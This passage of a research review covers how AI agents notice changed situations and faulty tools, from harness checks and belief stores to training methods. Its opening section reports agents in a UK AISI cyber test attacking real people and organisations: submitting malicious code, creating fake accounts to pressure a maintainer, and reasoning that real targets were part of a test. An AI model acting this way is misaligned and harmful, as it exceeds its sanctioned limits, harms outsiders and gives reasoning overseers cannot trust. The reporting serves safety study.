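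### When the agent is wrong about its setting

Some of an agent's assumptions are about its whole situation, such as whether it is in a simulation and whether its actions can affect real people. Safety testers often put agents in simulated settings, so an agent may have good reason to suspect it is in one. It then needs to notice if that was never true or has stopped being true.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them access to the real internet and turned off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case,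 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

An obvious possible explanation was that the agent was mistaken about its setting. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

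Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The instructions were false from the start, so the models needed to revise what they had been told, much as an agent should when it finds a mistake in its notes. In the AISI test, internet access was intentional.

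AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026). The result is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it mistakenly thought its targets were simulated.

The model might not have believed what it was told, and it would have been right not to, because the replays were simulated. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these experiments, found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So at least some of the time, it could give the answer that fit what it was told and still act as if that answer didn't matter.

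A direct question may also prompt a model to consider something it otherwise overlooks. This could explain why models in STALE recognised an outdated fact when asked about it but not while planning a commute. The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model did consider the matter while working. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model may have adopted this belief because it allowed the plan to go ahead, in which case correcting the belief would do little to change the action. The experiments don't establish this, but they do show that the model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it acted.

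Models from other companies showed similar results. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may therefore have attacked less because they cared more about real people or because they were more suspicious of the test. Greater suspicion of the test would not protect people outside it.

Researchers could better separate what the model believes from how it acts by varying the strength of the evidence that the people are real and, at each level, asking a separate copy of the model whether they are. If the stated belief followed the evidence but the attack rate did not change, better detection of the real situation would not prevent the attacks.

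An agent can therefore notice that a situation has changed and still fail to act on it. If a harness asks the agent whether its assumptions still hold, the agent can answer correctly and then immediately do something that contradicts its answer. With a commute plan, the result is bad advice, but where an action could harm someone, the harness has to check the action itself.

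## What makes agents better at telling change from noise?

If an agent can recognise a problem and still ignore it, better detection alone won't make it reliable. Researchers have tried moving the judgement to the harness, a separate monitor, or a store of rules that experience can overturn. They have also tried training the model to judge better.

### Checks in the harness

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied tools that report success but return a plausible wrong number. Their system, SilentGuard, tests each result against properties that any working tool must have. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many of its human samples are frozen. The answers to three queries have to add up:

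N(human and frozen) + N(human and not frozen) = N(human).

If the catalogue holds 150 human samples and silently ignores the condition about freezing, all three queries return 150, and the counts fail the sum check. The harness sends the extra queries itself. If the check fails, it repeats the call once. If the check fails again, it withholds the number from the model.

The table gives averages for seven open models. The faults in this test persisted, so repeating a call gave the same wrong number.

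| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers, faulty tool | Correct answers, healthy tool |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74% | 85% |
| Warns the model | 70% | 86% |
| Warns the model and lets it answer "cannot be determined" | 18% | 84% |
| Withholds the number (SilentGuard) | 2% | 85% |

The warning contained the right evidence, but the models usually reported the number anyway. Among three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, the warning cut wrong answers from 89% to 11% for one but left the other two above 50%. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy with a healthy tool fell from 92% to 20%. They mostly refused to answer, apparently because they now treated even a healthy tool as faulty.

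SilentGuard prevents wrong answers but rarely recovers right ones. In 96% of runs with a faulty tool, the open models answered that the count couldn't be determined. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 24%.

The check needs no extra calls to a language model, only extra queries to the tool. Sometimes an even simpler check is enough. On nine real public services with slightly wrong documentation, wrong answers fell from 90% to 21% when the harness rejected any request with a parameter name missing from the service's published specification. Most of the rejected requests ended in correct answers, because the agent could fix the name and try again.

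### What a second look rules out

If a repeated call passes the check, the first failure was probably a brief fault. If it fails again, the fault affected more than one call, but it could still be an outage that will end in a minute.

A second failure is also weak evidence that the check itself is right. When no exact property is available, SilentGuard uses rules learned from past results, such as that a certain field is always positive. A genuine refund could break that rule, and would break it again on the second call. Dip and colleagues found that false alarms from learned rules repeat, so in these cases the second failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds no evidence. SilentGuard estimates the false alarm rate of a rule that held in n earlier results as 1/(n + 2), and withholds a result only if this rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean examples. No rule had that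 many, so the learned rules only produced warnings.

Repeating every call without any check works well for brief faults. In a test where the fault affected one call, agents that did this completed 60% of tasks, compared with 48% for SilentGuard. With persistent faults, this approach left 74% of answers wrong. It also duplicated bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run on average, so an agent should only repeat calls that are safe to repeat.

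SilentGuard checks each result separately, so it can show that a tool is ignoring a filter but not whether that behavior is new.

### Checking only the assumptions that matter

Agents often save procedures, known as skills, for later use. A skill for deploying a website might mention dozens of links, version numbers and settings, any of which can change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGuard, a monitor that checks for such changes before the agent relies on the skill. SkillGuard lists the outside facts that the skill mentions, and a language model marks each one as operational or incidental. A version number in an installation command is operational because a wrong number could make the skill fail, while the same number in a comment is incidental and SkillGuard ignores it.

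Checking every value a skill mentions raises false alarms because harmless changes add up. If a skill mentions 20 values that it doesn't depend on, and each has a 2% chance of changing between checks, at least one will change about a third of the time. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a monitor that checked every value raised false alarms in 40% of cases, mostly because of real changes that didn't affect the skill. It still found only 30% of the real problems.

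In the main test, SkillGuard received the old and new values for each change and had to decide whether the skill depended on the old one. With all five language models tested, every alarm was correct (100% precision). Recall, the share of real problems found, ranged from 24% with the weakest model to 76% with the best. SkillGuard also raised no alarms in 599 control cases, but 349 of those involved only reformatting or no change. A value really changed in the other 250, which are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

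A live test on 49 real skills was harder, because nobody told SkillGuard what had changed. It found 12 of the 22 outdated skills. It also flagged two skills labelled up to date, but the researchers later decided both alarms were right.

Knowing which assumption failed makes repairs easier. A language model fixed 78% of skills in one attempt when it was told which assumption had failed, but 10% when it was told only that the skill was out of date. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 60%, which was not significantly worse than 78%. SkillGuard's repairs used about 10,000 tokens per skill. SkillGuard did worst on changes to how users log in, where it repaired none of three cases.

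These tests had no noise, since a version number has either changed or it hasn't. SkillGuard identifies which changes matter. Checking an assumption like "this tool works nine times in ten" also requires a statistical test.

### Rules that experience can overturn

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a store of rules about how its environment works. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, Y will happen." The agent can normally rely on a rule only after the rule has held in at least two episodes with different objects. Ordinary program code counts these episodes, so the language model can't mark its own guesses as reliable.

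The researchers tested this in a small grid game that changes partway through without notice. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works, the blue one works in the first 20 episodes, and the green one works in the last 20. Two versions of the game add another hidden rule. The comparison agent has a "frozen world model". It uses the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict what will happen, but learned rules can't affect its predictions or plans.

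| Hidden rules | Frozen model, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the working key opens the door | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |
| The box also lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| The key only unlocks the door, and opening it takes a second, empty-handed attempt | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |

The gap mainly shows the value of learning the hidden rules at all. The frozen model lost nothing at the switch because it had never learned that the blue key worked. EvoBelief had spent many of the early episodes learning about the box, so its rise from 62% to 95% doesn't mean that the switch helped. An agent that could learn rules but never drop them would be a better comparison for testing whether EvoBelief detects change.

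In one run, an experiment in episode 6 confirmed that the blue key opened the locked door, and the agent used this rule in its plans until episode 20. The rule failed at the first decision of episode 21 and again in episode 22. After the second failure, EvoBelief set aside the evidence from before the switch and started experimenting again. The agent succeeded in episode 24, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed a new rule for the green key.

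EvoBelief has several protections against dropping a rule because of bad luck. It ignores failures caused by the harness, such as a command that the game couldn't read. It treats a test as inconclusive if the rule's condition didn't clearly hold or the result was ambiguous. An established rule loses its old evidence only after failures in two separate episodes. A rule that loses its authority keeps its record, so later evidence can restore the rule.

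However, the game has no randomness, so these protections were never tested against bad luck. Ye's instruction to switch tools after one failure has the same limitation. Suppose a rule correctly describes an action that works nine times in ten, and the agent uses it once per episode. Over 20 episodes, the action will fail at least twice 61% of the time. Even if the agent dropped the rule only after failures in two consecutive episodes, it would drop this correct rule 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy environments would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

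The experiments use up some of the agent's 24 steps, but in the two harder versions EvoBelief still needed only 98 calls to the language model per episode, compared with 178 for the frozen model, which kept going until it ran out of steps.

### When one outdated fact affects others

Dropping a belief may not be enough if the agent has already based other conclusions or plans on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of an agent that has noted a vacancy at a hotel, recommended the hotel and planned a trip around it. If the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the note about the vacancy as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as historical. It finds the affected notes by following recorded links between them, so it doesn't change a similar note about another hotel.

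In a test of 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly and the best alternative 90%. The whole difference came from questions with outdated premises. A separate step that compares each question with the outdated facts mattered much more than spreading the change to dependent notes. Without the comparison, errors on the 100 questions with outdated premises rose from 3 to 50. Without the spreading, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

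The test's small size limits what it can show about spreading. Each case had six old notes, and the model could see five entries at once, so it usually saw the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links between notes by hand. PACMI never marked a valid note as outdated, but no case contained a dependent note that should have stayed valid, so the test could hardly have revealed this kind of false alarm. PACMI made 400 extra calls to a language model, four times as many as the next highest method.

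Keeping old notes is useful in itself. A method that overwrote them answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. It would also have nothing to restore if a reported change turned out to be false, and a false report does more damage once it has spread to other notes.

### Reading about the change

Documents can sometimes explain a change that is unclear from the numbers alone. Dudley and colleagues improved forecasts by giving a model the dates of scheduled changes. Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, tested whether a language model could help find changes without being given their dates. They used 14 daily series on the US Treasury market and wider economy from 2010 to 2024, along with minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings.

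Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each pair of consecutive meeting minutes and proposed dates when policy had changed, and a statistical test checked those dates against the market data. A statistical detector also proposed dates from the data, and Claude judged whether the minutes could explain a change at that time. The researchers combined the dates that passed these checks into a final list and compared it with 26 known policy changes.

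| Detector | Recall alone | Recall with text | Precision alone | Precision with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PELT | 58% | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| Binary segmentation | 65% | 88% | 71% | 56% |
| Bai–Perron | 62% | 92% | 64% | 63% |
| PCMCI | 35% | 88% | 69% | 77% |

Adding text raised recall by 23 to 53 percentage points. Precision changed little for two detectors, rose for one and fell sharply for binary segmentation. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because if the dates from the text and the detector for the same change are more than two weeks apart, both can stay on the list but only one can count as correct.

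The text-based proposals did well by themselves, with 77% recall and 87% precision. Adding a detector found more changes but always lowered precision. All of Claude's proposals passed the statistical test, including three that matched no known change, so the test added nothing.

The conditions also favoured the text. Most of the 26 changes were decisions or statements by the Federal Reserve, and Claude had probably read about many of them in training. Yi and colleagues report that the text usually gave the exact date of the change. A live system would have been much slower, because the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting and the statistical test used 90 days of data from after each proposed date.

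An agent that reads a tool's status page or list of recent updates could learn of a small change long before failures reveal it, but only if the provider has announced it.

### Training the model

BeliefTrack, the benchmark in which models list the hidden rules or circuit faults that are still possible, can also be used to train them. Xu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward measured how much the model's list overlapped with the correct one, calculated as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

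The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, under the same strict scoring as before.

| Test and failure | No training | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: wrong after evidence that changed nothing | 47% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules: wrong after a correction | 60% | 8% | 34% |
| Rules: misled by an irrelevant message | 84% | 19% | 42% |
| Circuits: wrong after evidence that changed nothing | 43% | 12% | 20% |
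| Circuits: wrong after a correction | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Circuits: misled by an irrelevant message | 95% | 16% | 35% |

Gains on one task partly transferred to the other, more strongly from rules to circuits than from circuits to rules. The model also got much better at ignoring irrelevant messages, although its training included none. It made fewer errors both when the correct list changed and when it stayed the same, so it had not become generally more or less likely to change its answer. Its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge did not fall.

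*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which models stick to their earlier reasoning after a user corrects the facts. The method rewards both correct answers and answers that the original model would likely have given if it had received all the correct facts at once.

Four small models were trained with the new method on mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with corrected facts rose from 81% to 90%. But reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached 88%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly better than the new method. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, Qwen3-4B improved from 37% to 55% and the other three models improved by 4 to 7 percentage points. The programming problems only added facts and never corrected any, so these results don't show whether a better response to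 corrections transfers to programming.

Chen and colleagues found that their trained models still stayed close to their earlier answers when those had been good, and departed from them more when they had been bad. The models therefore seem to have overcome inertia by becoming more selective rather than by ignoring their history, which would be a poor solution.

Agents with long histories tend to imitate their own past actions. To counter this, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to prefer the actions they would choose with a shorter history (*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*). The training required no measure of success, and it improved performance across eight environments.

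The reward matters because it can easily penalise only one kind of error. For agents playing text games, *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses a reward that multiplies the share of new facts the agent recorded by one minus the share of its beliefs that are outdated. The formula does not penalise the agent for discarding an old belief that is still true.

None of these studies trained models on random variation. In BeliefTrack, every label is correct unless a message corrects it, and the users in Chen and colleagues' experiment are always right in the end. Training on corrections that are always right could make a model quicker to accept a mistaken one. A model would probably need to train on noisy records, some with unannounced changes and some without, to learn to tell a broken tool from a run of bad luck. The small transformers trained from scratch learned from records like these.

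### A worked design for one agent

An agent that looks up addresses and sends parcels could combine several of these remedies. Suppose again that its address tool normally fails one time in ten, and that the main worry is that failures will rise to one in two.

The harness runs the same CUSUM as before on the results (up 1.61 for a failure, down 0.59 for a success), but with two thresholds:

| Running sum | What happens | If the tool is healthy | If the tool now fails half the time |
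|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | The agent starts probing the tool | About every 100 calls | After about 6 calls |
| 6.91 | The harness treats the tool as broken | At least 1,000 observations apart on average | After about 14 observations in total |

Two failures in a row are enough to reach the first threshold. The agent then moves its real work to a backup and probes the address tool by looking up customers whose addresses it already knows. Each probe updates the same running sum. If the sum falls to zero, the agent goes back to using the tool normally, and if it reaches 6.91, the harness confirms the alarm.

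Calls and probes feed into one sum, so the usual CUSUM guarantee still applies as long as probes fail as often as real calls would. Only about 6 of the 14 observations needed to confirm a breakdown are real lookups. Two failures in a row are 25 times as likely with a broken tool as with a healthy one. By the gambling argument behind CUSUM, a fair bet now worth $25 reaches $1,000 at most 2.5% of the time, so probing clears a healthy tool in at least 97.5% of such cases. This takes about nine probes.

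The probes should include both easy and hard addresses, or the agent may conclude that a tool works when it actually fails on hard ones. The agent should also space the probes out so that a brief network fault doesn't affect them all. Known addresses also let the agent catch a tool that returns plausible wrong answers.

If the tool breaks only once in 1,000 calls, the chance that it has broken may be only slightly above 50% even after a confirmed alarm. That is enough to justify switching to the backup, which the agent can easily undo, but not deleting every address it has looked up recently. Instead, the agent should mark the addresses found since the sum was last at zero as needing verification, much as PACMI does with dependent notes.

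An agent should ask a person when the average loss from acting would be greater than the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes up $5 of someone's time and there is a 10% chance that an address is wrong. Sending a $20 parcel would lose $2 on average, so the agent should send it. Sending a $400 parcel would lose $40 on average, so the agent should ask first. The harness should hold the $400 parcel until someone answers, because SilentGuard's results suggest that a warning often won't stop the model from acting.

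If the provider announces an update, the harness can lower the first threshold for a while, because a breakdown is more likely. After switching to the backup, the agent should keep testing the old tool occasionally so that it notices if it recovers.

The design would be poor at finding small changes. If the failure rate rose only to 20%, the sum would still fall by about 0.15 per call on average, so the agent might take a very long time to confirm the change. A second CUSUM tuned to that rate would find the change in about 60 calls if the harness allowed one more false alarm per 1,000.
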